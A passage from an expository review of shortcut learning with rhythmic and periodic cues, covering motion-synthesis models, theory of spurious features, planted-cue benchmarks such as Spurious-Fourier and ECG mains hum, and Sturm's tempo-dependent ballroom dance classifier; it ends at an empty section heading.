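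These results don't quite establish that the footfall cue is available to a motion model. The researchers measured the body's motion directly, whereas a motion model receives a smoothed path. Wang and colleagues also told their models whether the next step was a left or a right, which a footfall cue would have to reveal. Still, telling left from right is probably easier than predicting small variations in where a known foot will land, because the body sways in opposite directions on the two steps.

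### What a filter leaves

Smoothing the path before training weakens a fast ripple much more than a slow one. A Gaussian filter with a width of a quarter of a second leaves 29 percent of a walker's 1 Hz sway but only 0.7 percent of the 2 Hz ripple in forward speed, because doubling the frequency raises the surviving fraction to the fourth power. A good part of the sway, which distinguishes left from right, therefore survives the filter, while the ripple, which doesn't, is almost eliminated.

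The filter also removes noise. If the noise is independent from frame to frame at 20 frames per second, the same filter leaves about 24 percent of the noise's standard deviation, compared with 29 percent of the sway, so the cue would stand out slightly more to a model that reads one frame at a time. With a filter half a second wide, the cue would stand out much less, because only 0.7 percent of the sway is left, compared with 17 percent of the noise. These figures are again illustrative. Henter and colleagues did not report the width of their filter, so we can't calculate how much sway remained in their control signal.

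### Past poses as a source of phase

A model that receives its own recent output can find the phase without any help from the path. For a foot that swings as A cos θ and advances by an angle ω each frame,

yₜ = 2 cos(ω) yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂

At 20 frames per second and one stride per second, ω is 18 degrees and the first coefficient is about 1.9. Two past positions determine the next one exactly. With a whole pose, even one frame may be enough, since a bent knee and a lifted heel show which leg is swinging. This is consistent with the good ratings for the version of MoGlow with one frame of history.

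The rhythm in past poses is as useful as a ripple in the path. Because the model produces this rhythm itself, it remains available when an animator draws a smooth path.

Under this formula, if both past positions are zero, the next one is zero too, so a figure that starts from rest never takes a step unless something breaks the tie between left and right. MoGlow can break it by drawing a pose at random, and Henter and colleagues got competitive results whether they started it from a snippet of natural motion or from a static average pose. A squared-error model with feedback would have no random draw to break the tie. If uncertainty also made it predict the swing 5 percent too small at each frame, the errors would compound, and only 36 percent of the swing would remain after 20 frames.

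### When the cue adds nothing new

In the worked example, the cue provides information that the rest of the path does not. The definition of a spurious feature in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* requires this. The best possible predictor for the training data uses such a cue, so we can explain why a trained model uses it without assuming any special weakness of neural networks.

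A classifier may rely on the mains hum in a recording even when the recorded brain activity contains enough information for a diagnosis. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this situation, in which a stable feature determines the answer and the shortcut adds no information.

Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident in its correct answers. A linear model that can classify every training example correctly therefore keeps moving towards the solution with the largest margin. The margin is the model's score in favour of the right answer on its least certain example, relative to the size of its weights. A shortcut with large numerical values produces a large score from a small weight. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on some examples,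 but the model can memorise these from random noise in their other inputs.

Puli and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 training examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the stable feature, always indicated the right answer. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger and agreed with the answer in 90 percent of cases. The trained model classified all the training data correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40 percent when the experimenters reversed the shortcut's correlation with the answer. The proof assumes a linear model, a perfect stable feature and a shortcut that is both large and reliable.

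This account does not apply to the motion models, because squared error penalises predictions that are too large as well as those that are too small. On the same data, ordinary least squares would put all its weight on the perfect feature.

In linear regression, dependence on spurious features can come from regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly use to improve accuracy on new data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed the case where the answer depends only on core features but spurious features are correlated with them. They measured dependence by combining the spurious part of one example with the core part of another, like a truck pasted onto the blue background of a boat picture, and checking how far the output still followed the first example's answer. With enough data and no regularisation, the average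 dependence was zero, but it appeared when they added the penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty giving the lowest error on the training distribution lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model depend more on the spurious features. A developer who tunes a model on held-out data in the usual way would therefore choose a model that relies on them to some extent. The result assumes Gaussian data, a linear relationship, and core features that contain everything the model needs. The last assumption is false in the walking example, where least squares gives the cue a gain of 27.8 without any penalty.

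Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found another way shortcuts can persist under squared error. They assumed a linear network and clustered data, with most examples in clusters that carry the shortcut. The network learns the directions associated with those clusters faster, and gives them more weight even after training, if the examples within a cluster vary. The network still preferred the shortcut when they controlled the margin, so the mechanism described by Puli and colleagues cannot be the only cause.

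### A preference for easy features

Much of the theory starts from the observation that networks learn some features more easily than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this precise by measuring a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. In one dataset, a single coordinate separated the two classes with one cut. Along every other coordinate, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

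Each coordinate was enough to classify every example, yet the networks used only the simplest. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100 percent accuracy once the simple one was removed. In a further test, the simple coordinate could give only 95 percent accuracy, while the others could still give 100 percent. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple one and misclassified about 5 percent of examples.

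Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a dataset with one simple and one slightly more complex coordinate. Their experiments included a recurrent network, but the data were points with 50 coordinates and no real order in time, so the results don't show which rhythms are simple for a network.

Complexity is only one reason a network may prefer a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built datasets with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but numerically larger. When the difference in size was large enough, nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and the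 effect was stronger in deeper networks.

Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, but the two setups differ. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the model favoured the shortcut partly because it could use hundreds of noisy inputs to memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' data had no such inputs, and the classes overlapped, so no model could get every example right. Hermann and colleagues also explained the bias in nonlinear networks theoretically, but their explanation applies to very wide two-layer networks and relies on an approximation for tightly clustered data.

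If ease of learning decides which features a network relies on, a spurious feature that is hard to learn should be harmless. Murali, Puli and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) with pairs of pictures stacked one above the other. The network had to classify the lower picture as a coat or a dress, and in training the upper picture always matched the correct answer. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than clothing, accuracy with that half blanked out was 51 percent. When it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder, accuracy on the same test was 99 percent. Both kinds of upper picture predicted the answer perfectly in training, so the difference was in how easy they were to learn.

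LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone. A third, spurious input nearly always matches the answer. They proved that the network learns the spurious input first, at an exponential rate, and that this then hinders it from learning the real rule. The trained network classifies nearly all typical examples correctly and nearly all exceptions wrongly, even with enough data to have learned the rule if the spurious input had been absent.

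The proof covers two-layer networks and requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the rule but retains the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) contains a similar proof that training favours spurious features early on, for very wide networks and a simplified model of the data.

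Randomness in training may also affect the outcome. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats training examples as players that pull the network towards either a core feature or a shortcut. In this analysis, the network comes to rely on the shortcut when each update uses the whole training set, and on the core feature when each update uses a small random batch. Consistent with this analysis, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour in experiments with coloured digits, while random noise in the pictures increased it. The theory makes the strong assumption that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. It need not conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, which required very large batches.

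The strength of such preferences varies with a model's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes much of the bias to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers have a stronger bias towards simple functions than LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in the MoGlow study.

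### Is a rhythm easy to learn?

None of these papers answers this for periodic cues, but some of the theory lets us work out a partial answer. Suppose a model sees a window of N readings. A sine wave of known frequency but unknown phase is a mixture of two patterns, a sine and a cosine, so all its variance lies in two of the N possible directions. If the window has 20 readings and contains one full cycle, the sine wave has ten times as much variance in each of those two directions as an irregular signal of the same strength whose variance is spread evenly over all 20.

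In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues analysed, the error along a direction shrinks as exp(−rλt), where t is training time, r is the learning rate and λ is essentially the average squared size of the data in that direction. Such a network would learn to use the sine wave ten times faster than any one component of the irregular signal, and this advantage grows with the length of the window. A steady rhythm also repeats the same information throughout a recording, and Hermann and colleagues list repetition as one of the things that make a feature more available.

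This applies to rules that use the phase of a rhythm, like the gain in the worked example. Detecting whether a hum is present is harder from the raw waveform. If the hum's phase is random, the average waveform is flat with or without it, so no weighted sum of the readings separates the two cases cleanly, and the model needs a nonlinear step such as squaring. If the developer supplies a spectrum instead, the hum appears as a single large number and a linear rule is enough. Whether a cue is simple or complex therefore depends on the input format. This also matters for planted frequency cues, such as the one in Spurious-Fourier, a dataset in the *WOODS* collection.

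Preprocessing can also change how available a cue is. Henter and colleagues rescaled each of the three control inputs to have the same variance. Their training data included sidestepping, which has much larger sideways speeds than the faint sway of forward walking, so the sway probably remained a small part of the sideways input. If the data had contained only forward walking, rescaling would have magnified the sway until it was as large as the changes in forward speed.

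### Why spectral bias is a different matter

Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. Frequency here usually means how quickly the model's output changes as its input values change, not frequency in time, so spectral bias does not by itself imply that networks prefer slow rhythms to fast ones.

The rule in the worked example multiplies s by 27.8, so it is a straight line, and it is equally simple whether s oscillates once a second or 50 times a second. The alternating bands of Shah and colleagues, in contrast, require a function that goes up and down repeatedly as one coordinate increases, although their data contain no rhythm in time. The two meanings of frequency coincide only when the input is time, as in a network that receives the time t and returns the height of a wave at that moment. Such a network would tend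 to fit the slow waves first.

Lim and colleagues use "spectral bias" for the faster learning of directions with large eigenvalues, the sense behind the exp(−rλt) formula. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes spectral bias from distributional simplicity bias, the tendency to learn averages first, then correlations, then more complicated statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns, and that low frequencies happen to be common in nature.

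Some sequence models favour slow rhythms. Many forecasting models first divide a series into patches of several consecutive readings. Yu and colleagues gave two versions of one such model, Chronos-Bolt, signals that combined a slow and a fast wave. The version with patches of 16 readings largely failed to capture the fast wave, while the version with single-reading patches could follow it. In the large-patch version, slow components dominated the part of the network that decides which patches to use. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because slow components carry most of the structure in typical training data, while fast ones often look like noise. If so, a daily or yearly cycle would be more likely to become a shortcut in such a model than a ripple lasting only a few readings.

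## Experiments with planted cues

In recorded data, it is hard to know how well a rhythm predicts the correct answer, or what else in the input carries the same information. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting their own cue. They choose how often it matches the correct answer, train a model on the data, and then change only the cue. If the model's answers change, it depended on the cue.

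### A slow wave and a fast wave

Spurious-Fourier, a dataset in the 2022 collection *WOODS*, is an early example that uses rhythms. Each signal is the sum of a slow wave, at 2 or 4 Hz, and a fast wave, at 7 or 9 Hz. A small recurrent network receives half a second of the signal as 50 readings and predicts one of two labels. The fast wave's frequency matches the label 75 percent of the time in all the data. The slow wave's frequency matches it 80 percent of the time in one training set, 90 percent in another, and only 10 percent in the test set.

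A network that used only one of the waves would get these scores:

| Strategy | Training sets, on average | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the slow wave | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the fast wave | 75% | 75% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% |

The best strategy on the training data is to follow the slow wave every time and ignore the fast one, because when the two point to different labels, the slow wave is right almost twice as often (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75, if their errors are independent). The trained network scored 9.8 percent on the test set, so it did almost exactly that. If it had followed the fast wave in one disagreement in ten, it would have scored 16.5 percent.

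Next to this figure, the benchmark's summary gives an in-distribution accuracy of 74.5 percent. According to the appendix, this is the accuracy of a second network, which was trained on all three sets and tested on the one with the reversed slow wave. It is easily mistaken for the first network's accuracy on data like its training data, which should be about 85 percent. The researchers chose this comparison because any network that follows the fast wave can reach 75 percent on the reversed set, but none can be expected to reach 85 percent there unless it has learned of the reversal.

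Across all three sets, the slow wave matches the label only 60 percent of the time, so the fast wave is more accurate, and the network trained on all three switched to it. A fairly small share of reversed data would be enough to give the fast wave this advantage. If a share q of the training data came from the reversed set, the slow wave would be right in 85 − 75q percent of cases, which falls below the fast wave's 75 percent once q exceeds about 13 percent.

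Taken literally, the appendix's recipe for generating the data makes the fast wave match the label perfectly and the slow wave irrelevant. A network trained on such data should have scored close to 100 percent on the test set, so the recipe is probably misstated.

Spurious-Fourier shows that a network can base its decisions entirely on one frequency cue even though it is able to use the other. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the slow wave was the better predictor in training. Any method that minimises average error should have chosen it, whichever features are easy for that method to learn. The dataset also falls outside Wen and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, which rules out such an advantage in training. Testing for a preference for slow rhythms would require making the fast wave the more reliable predictor.

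The same collection includes a task with a non-periodic cue. In its coloured-digit videos, four handwritten digits appear one after another, and the network must decide whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even. Colour replaces the slow wave as the cue, with the same percentages. Ordinary training led to a test accuracy of 10.1 percent, so the collapse does not require a periodic cue.

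In another version of the videos, the colour matches the label 90 percent of the time on the first frame that the network has to label, 80 percent on the next and 10 percent on the last. A network trained on all of these frames scored 90 percent on the last one. Following the digits would have given 75 percent there and following the colour 10 percent, so the network had evidently learned to reverse the colour rule on that frame.

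### How the specialised algorithms did

The researchers also tested eight training algorithms designed for distribution shift. One, VREx, penalises differences in loss between the training sets, on the theory that a reliable feature works equally well in all of them. Another, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), favours features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training set.

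In principle, this should work for Spurious-Fourier. If error rates serve as a simple stand-in for the loss, a network that follows the slow wave is wrong 20 percent of the time in one training set and 10 percent in the other, which gives a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A network that follows the fast wave is wrong 25 percent of the time in both, so its variance is zero. If the penalty multiplies the variance by more than 40, the network that follows the fast wave has the lower penalized loss.

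Yet all eight algorithms scored between 9.2 and 10.4 percent on the test set because of how the researchers chose among trained networks. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random settings, including different penalty strengths, and kept the network that scored highest on held-out data from the training sets. The slow wave was just as reliable in those data, so a network that had learned to ignore it would have scored about 75 percent and been rejected in favor of one that scored 85 percent.

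When the researchers instead chose the network that did best on data from the test set, VREx reached 63.7 percent and IRM 58.8. The other six algorithms scored between 10.0 and 21.5 percent, and ordinary training scored 12.1. A developer can't normally choose a network this way, because it requires labelled examples of the shift the network is supposed to withstand. VREx and IRM also did worse than ordinary training on five real datasets, averaging 59.6 and 62.6 percent, compared with 66.4. They may have discarded features that varied in reliability but were still useful.

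VREx can detect an unreliable cue only if the cue's reliability differs between the training sets. This seriously limits its use against a cue like a walker's sway, which may keep time with the feet in every recording. A model that uses the sway would then do equally well in all the training sets, so there would be no difference in performance to penalise.

### Mains hum in heart recordings

Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted a rhythm in real electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, rather than in a very simple signal made of two waves. They added mains hum to 98 percent of the recordings from patients with a myocardial infarction, or heart attack, and to 2 percent of the others. After training a network on these recordings, they tested it on new ones, a random half of which had the hum.

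Varam and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a recording with an infarction higher than one without. A rule based only on the hum would have an AUC of 0.98 in training and 0.5, or chance level, in the test. They repeated the experiment with two other planted cues, and the networks' AUC on new recordings was 0.67 to 0.69 in all three cases. The networks had therefore learned something about the heart, but the hum alone could still flip 81 percent of the infarction calls.

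The study tested whether language models can diagnose and repair such faults by editing a network's weights directly. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edited the three networks, the AUC rose to between 0.84 and 0.86, and the hum no longer flipped any infarction calls. So the recordings contained good evidence of infarction that the original network had failed to use properly.

The other two cues, which were not periodic, were a calibration pulse at the start of the recording and a filter that removed fine detail. The pulse could flip 91 percent of infarction calls and the filter could flip 75 percent. The hum's effect fell between the two.

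These percentages come from networks that Varam and colleagues had selected. They kept a network only if its AUC was at least 0.05 below that of one trained without the cue, at least 10 percent of its infarction calls changed, and removing the cue from the input recovered less than 80 percent of the lost performance. The selection made sense for a study of repairs, but we can't use the results to estimate how often a network comes to depend on a planted hum.

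Other experiments have planted simpler cues. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a network that used static noise inserted in ECGs from the same public collection. Ibarra and colleagues raised a network's test loss by adding a shortcut at a single point in each training series. Models do not always come to depend on a planted cue. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), sound classifiers showed signs of depending on four of five background sounds, but not on the clock sound that accompanied barking dogs.

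### A noise level tied to a walker's path

Experiments with non-periodic cues can show other ways in which a dependence fails. In Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, the task was to predict where pedestrians would walk over the next 4.8 seconds from their positions over the previous 3.2. Along with each position, the network received a number that was supposed to represent the noise in the measurement. The experimenters calculated it from the shape of the path:

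σₜ = α(γₜ + 1)

Here γₜ is the squared change in the walker's velocity over eight time steps, and α is a scale factor. Liu and colleagues were thinking of real crowds, where people block the camera's view of one another and swerve to avoid collisions, so noisy measurements and curved paths tend to occur together.

The network observed only eight time steps, and γ compares the velocity at each of them with the velocity eight steps later, so every noise value in the cue depended partly on the movement that the network had to predict.

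Liu and colleagues trained the network on data from four locations with α set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, then tested it at a fifth location with values of up to 64. It did well within the training range, but at 64 the average distance between predicted and actual positions roughly tripled. In one plotted example, the predicted walker slowed abruptly as α increased, although the recorded positions were the same each time.

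Only the noise value changed, so it must have caused the errors. But someone who walks straight ahead at a constant speed has γ = 0, and so a noise value of α. For such a walker, that value never exceeded 8 in training but was 64 in the most extreme test. The network may have failed partly because it had to extrapolate to unfamiliar numbers, not only because it relied on a misleading cue. Spurious-Fourier doesn't have this problem because its test signals contain the same four frequencies as its training signals.

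A penalty similar to IRM worked well here, and the predictions hardly changed as α increased. The noise scale varied eightfold between the training locations, which gave the penalty a large difference to act on. In Spurious-Fourier, by contrast, the slow wave's reliability varied only between 80 and 90 percent.

### The timing of measurements

The timing of measurements can also serve as a cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, using a planted cue in smartphone data and a natural one in hospital records.

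The planted-cue experiment used recordings of six activities from a phone's motion sensors. Each example lasts 2.56 seconds and has 128 time steps, and the experiment kept the readings from about a fifth of them. Each activity had its own pattern of kept readings, and the pattern matched the activity in 90 percent of the training examples. A network that relied only on the timing of the readings would get every test example right when the pattern matched the activity, and every one wrong when the pattern belonged to a different activity.

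The trained network scored 94.0 percent when the timing agreed with the activity, 58.0 percent when the timing was neutral, and 42.6 percent when it conflicted. Random guessing among six activities would score about 17 percent, so the network was getting some information from the movement itself even when the timing conflicted.

The comparison between agreement and conflict is important because unfamiliar timing can lower accuracy on its own. Kim and colleagues also trained a network on randomly timed readings with no planted link. Its accuracy was 79.9 percent on similar data, but between 54 and 69 percent on six other timing patterns with the same number of readings. In the planted experiment, the network had seen the timing patterns in training, but the activity that went with them had changed.

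Twelve algorithms for distribution shift scored between 30.3 and 44.9 percent when the timing conflicted with the activity, and only two beat ordinary training. This fits the limitation of VREx described above, because Kim and colleagues kept the link between timing and activity stable across the training environments. Their own method, PRISM, reached 49.1 percent. It thins out each training example in four random ways and learns from the version with the largest error. PRISM followed the misleading timing about as often as ordinary training did, so Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage to better use of the movement data.

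The researchers used the hospital data, which contained no planted cue, to train a model to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The model's only input was a grid showing which of 11 measurements staff had recorded at each step over 24 hours, not the measured values. Its predictions were well above chance, probably because staff monitor patients more closely when their condition worsens. They became markedly less accurate when the researchers tested the model in another region of the United States, where hospitals may have different routines.

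This shows that the timing of measurements carries information in real records and that the information doesn't transfer well. Only the planted cue in the phone data supports the further conclusion that a model with access to the measured values would rely on the timing instead.

Some timing patterns are periodic, such as equally spaced readings from a nurse's hourly round, but others are not, such as a burst of tests during an emergency. Kim and colleagues' benchmark includes both regular spacing and readings bunched near the beginning, middle or end. The accuracies for agreement and conflict combine several patterns, so they can't be attributed to periodic timing.

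### From planted cues to natural ones

Because the experimenter knows the ground truth about a planted cue, a single test result was enough to reveal the model's dependence on it in Spurious-Fourier. Experimenters can also use planted cues to check a diagnostic method before applying it to data whose cues are unknown.

Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance*, used planted cues for such a check. In recordings of brain activity, rhythms appear in the spectrum as peaks on a background that slopes down towards high frequencies. The background can be informative too, though researchers often assume that networks use the peaks. Bindra and Panwar simulated spectra in which either the peaks or the background carried the answer, then flattened the background. Accuracy dropped to chance when only the background had carried the answer. When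 the peaks had carried it, the flattened spectra still contained usable information.

They then applied the method to networks trained on real recordings. Flattening the background reduced one network's accuracy at telling sleep from waking from 94 to 50 percent, averaged over the two classes. It hardly affected a network of the same design trained to tell which fist a person was imagining moving, whose accuracy went from 74.4 to 73.9 percent. These two results depend on what the recordings contain, so no simulation could have predicted them. They do not show that the background is a spurious cue for sleep, because the background changes with a person's level of arousal.

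Experimenters choose how strong a planted cue is. Strong cues, like those in the ECG study and Spurious-Fourier, make a model's dependence easy to see, but they don't show how common or how strong such cues are in ordinary data. In *WOODS*, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is 64.7 percentage points for Spurious-Fourier, but between 5 and 33 points for five real datasets.

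The causes of the real gaps are also much less clear. One of the five datasets consists of sleep recordings from five machines, and accuracy is about 12 points lower on a machine absent from training. The researchers had filtered out everything above 30 Hz, so mains hum, which is at 50 or 60 Hz, is an unlikely cause. The gap could come from some other trace of the machines, or from differences between the patients, whose average age ranged from 26 on one machine to 73 on another.

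None of these experiments planted a cue in the phase of a rhythm, which is the kind of cue the footfall hypothesis is about. The cues were the presence of the hum and the frequency of the slow wave. To test phase, an experimenter could make two versions of perfectly smooth walking paths with an artificial sway added. The sway would keep time with the recorded footsteps in the first version and start at a random point in each clip in the second. Its strength and frequency would be the same in both, so if only a model trained on the first version did badly on smooth paths, the phase of the sway would be the reason.

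## Cases found in music, body sensors and gait recordings

When nobody has planted a cue, researchers have to guess what it is, then change it without altering the rest of the input. This is fairly easy in music, because audio software can change the speed of a recording without changing its pitch. Bob Sturm, a music informatics researcher, used this method on a classifier of ballroom dances and found that small changes in tempo ruined its accuracy. Studies using recordings from cameras and body sensors have found similar-looking faults, but few changed the suspected cue directly.

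### A ballroom classifier and its tempo

In 2013, systems built on a deep neural network won a contest for recognising genres of Latin music, with an accuracy of 77.6 percent. In *A closer look at deep learning neural networks with low-level spectral periodicity features*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis (2014) tried to find out why the method worked so well. The contest's data were not public, so they trained the same kind of network on BALLROOM, a collection of 698 half-minute excerpts of dance music. The network's accuracy on seven dances was 88 percent, according to *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm's account for general readers.

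The people who assembled BALLROOM wanted systems to learn the repeating rhythmic pattern of each dance. But ballroom dances also have official tempos, which the World Sport Dance Federation sets for competitions:

| Dance | Beats per minute |
|---|---|
| Waltz | 84–90 |
| Rumba | 100–108 |
| Samba | 100–104 |
| Cha-cha | 120–128 |
| Tango | 124–132 |
| Jive | 168–176 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 |
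| Quickstep | 200–208 |

Not every excerpt follows these rules, but most dances in the collection stay close to one tempo, so a program that measured only tempo could label many excerpts correctly. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, built one that gave each test excerpt the label of the training excerpt nearest to it in tempo. It did far better than chance, but it confused dances of similar tempo, and the network mostly didn't. When Sturm doubled or halved the tempos of certain dances, the program did about as well as the network. This adjustment requires already knowing the dance, so the adjusted program isn't a working classifier. The result only suggests that the network might combine tempo with another cue that separates dances of similar tempo.

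The "horse" in the title is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by its questioners. Sturm had introduced the term in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), which tested three music systems. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to other researchers, Sturm quoted its definition as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics.

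### Stretching the recordings

Before the ballroom network labels a recording, a program cuts it into ten-second segments and compares each segment with delayed copies of itself, at delays from 5 milliseconds to 4 seconds. This produces a list of 800 numbers for each segment, with high values at the delays where the music repeats. A waltz at 180 beats a minute, for instance, produces a peak about every one-third of a second, and its three highest peaks are about a second apart. The network labels each segment from this list rather than from the sound itself, and the recording gets the most common label.

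In the 2016 study, the network labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. Sturm changed the tempo of each of these 190 in steps of 1 percent until the network mislabelled it. Changes of at most about 6 percent reduced the accuracy to chance, which is 14.3 percent for seven dances. A change of 5 percent makes a 30-second excerpt 1.5 seconds longer or shorter. Changing the tempo could also correct the network's 16 mistakes, by moving those recordings towards the typical tempo of their dance.

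The changes were also small by dancers' standards. Twelve cha-chas needed an average increase of only 3.7 beats a minute, which left them at the edge of the official tempo range, and the network then labelled most of them as tangos.

Sturm also shifted the pitch of the recordings without changing their tempo, and shifts of up to 16 percent had little effect. This was expected, since the list of repetitions contains almost no information about pitch. The test is still a useful control because the same software made both kinds of change. If audible damage from the editing had caused the errors, pitch shifting should have caused some too.

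The input format helps explain why such a small tempo change matters. If a pattern repeats after 2 seconds, slowing the music by 5 percent moves the peak to 2.1 seconds, which is 20 places further down the list. The network has separate weights for each place, so its design does not link the two lists as versions of the same pattern. Sturm found that smoothing away details narrower than about a tenth of a second, roughly the distance this peak moves, did not change the network's scores.

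The fall to chance is a worst case, because Sturm searched for a harmful change separately for each recording. Random tempo changes do less damage. When Sturm applied 32 stretches of up to 15 percent to every test recording, the network still labelled about 66 percent of the waltzes and 47 percent of the cha-chas correctly. It mislabelled most recordings of every dance except the waltz, but its average result was well above chance.

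### Bare beats and random rhythms

Stretching shows that the network depended on some aspect of timing, but not that it depended on tempo alone. A network that had learned each dance's rhythmic pattern, but only at its usual tempo, might fail in the same way. Sturm therefore tested inputs that had a tempo but almost no other features.

Each of these 200 synthetic recordings repeated a short burst of noise at a steady rate of 50 to 260 bursts a minute. All had the same rhythm, the simplest possible one, but the network confidently assigned them to different dances according to their rate. The rates it assigned to jive, quickstep and tango matched the tempos of the training recordings for those dances, as well as half and double those tempos. The rates it assigned to cha-cha and rumba matched only double the training tempos, and those it assigned to samba matched only half.

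Next, Sturm stressed every second, third or fourth burst. A waltz has three beats to the bar, so a network that had learned this rhythm should have favoured the waltz label when every third burst was stressed. The network showed no clear tendency to do so, and most recordings kept the same label whatever the stress pattern.

With real recordings, Sturm could similarly make the model label every cha-cha in the test set as a rumba by changing the tempo to about 96 beats a minute, as a tango at 130, as a waltz at 142 or as a samba at 146. The instruments and the rhythmic pattern stayed the same.

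In the last experiment, Sturm generated 6,020 random rhythms with the instruments and tempo of a jive. The network assigned 447 of them to some dance with the greatest possible confidence, but labelled only 128 of those as jives. It labelled another 122 as waltzes, which tempo could explain, since Viennese waltzes have nearly the same tempo as jives and slow waltzes have half of it. But it labelled 79 as tangos, whose official tempo is neither similar to the jive's nor related to it by doubling. The network must therefore have used other details of timing besides tempo. Sturm concluded only that the network used some cue closely related to tempo, and that the patterns it rated most highly bore little resemblance to the rhythms of the dances.

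This is strong evidence because it comes from intervening on the input: changing the speed of real music changed the labels, and so did changing the speed of a meaningless beat. The experiments did not test how a network would behave if tempo and dance were unrelated in its training data. Sturm suggested breaking the link by stretching the training recordings at random, but did not try it.

### When tempo is the right answer

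Sturm acknowledged that a "horse" may be good enough for some applications. For example, tempo is a reliable cue for the network to tell a quickstep from a rumba in competition music, which has to follow the tempo rules.

Sturm replied that the collection's creators wanted to extract rhythmic patterns, and that the features they proposed for this did not change with tempo. The federation's rules determine which music dancers may use in competitions, not which rhythm makes a piece a cha-cha. The network would be little help to a musician looking for recordings with a cha-cha rhythm.

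It is less clear whether the network had a better cue. The audio contains the rhythmic patterns, but the list of repetitions stops at 4 seconds, and by Sturm's calculation it can describe a pattern only if two repetitions fit into that time. In music with four beats to the bar, a one-bar pattern meets this condition only above 120 beats a minute, so the rumba is too slow. Many of the cha-chas have a two-bar pattern, which would require 240 beats a minute. For these patterns, the preprocessing is partly at fault, because it removed much of the information before training. For faster dances with short patterns, such as the jive and the quickstep, the network could have used more of the rhythm than it evidently did.

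The accuracy figure revealed none of this. Sturm had argued since 2013 that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system recognises genre or relies on irrelevant factors, according to *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023). If a network recognised every waltz by its rhythm but guessed at the other six dances, its average accuracy across the dances would be only about 28.5 percent by Sturm's estimate, and it would rank far below the tempo-based network in a contest.

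### Latin music and tuning

The original contest used the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times larger than BALLROOM and appears to have a weaker link between tempo and label. *¿El Caballo Viejo?* describes a reconstruction of the winning system on that dataset. Tempo changes of at most 6 percent could again greatly reduce or improve its performance. The paper concludes that the system was exploiting "low-level absolute time characteristics".

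That conclusion is more careful than saying the system relied on tempo. If tempo predicts the label only weakly, sensitivity to tempo could just mean that the network learned patterns at fixed speeds. Such a network would still be fragile, because a band playing slightly faster than usual could mislead it, but the patterns it used might really belong to the genre. For the ballroom network, the experiments with bare beats make a tempo-like cue the better explanation.

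A classifier given a different representation of the sound can depend on a different frequency. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings and measured a genre classifier's accuracy after each shift. They were studying tuning frequency, the reference pitch to which musicians tune, usually close to 440 Hz for the A above middle C. They describe it as an irrelevant and confounding variable, and report that the classifier may have depended on it.

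Such a cue could be too subtle for most listeners to notice. An orchestra that tunes to 442 Hz instead of 440 Hz raises every note by less than half a percent. If recordings of one genre tended to share a tuning, a network that receives a fine-grained spectrum could use it to identify the genre. The ballroom network could not, because its preprocessing discards nearly all information about pitch. Its robustness to pitch shifts therefore comes from its input, and other music classifiers may not share it.

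### A heartbeat in a video without a pulse

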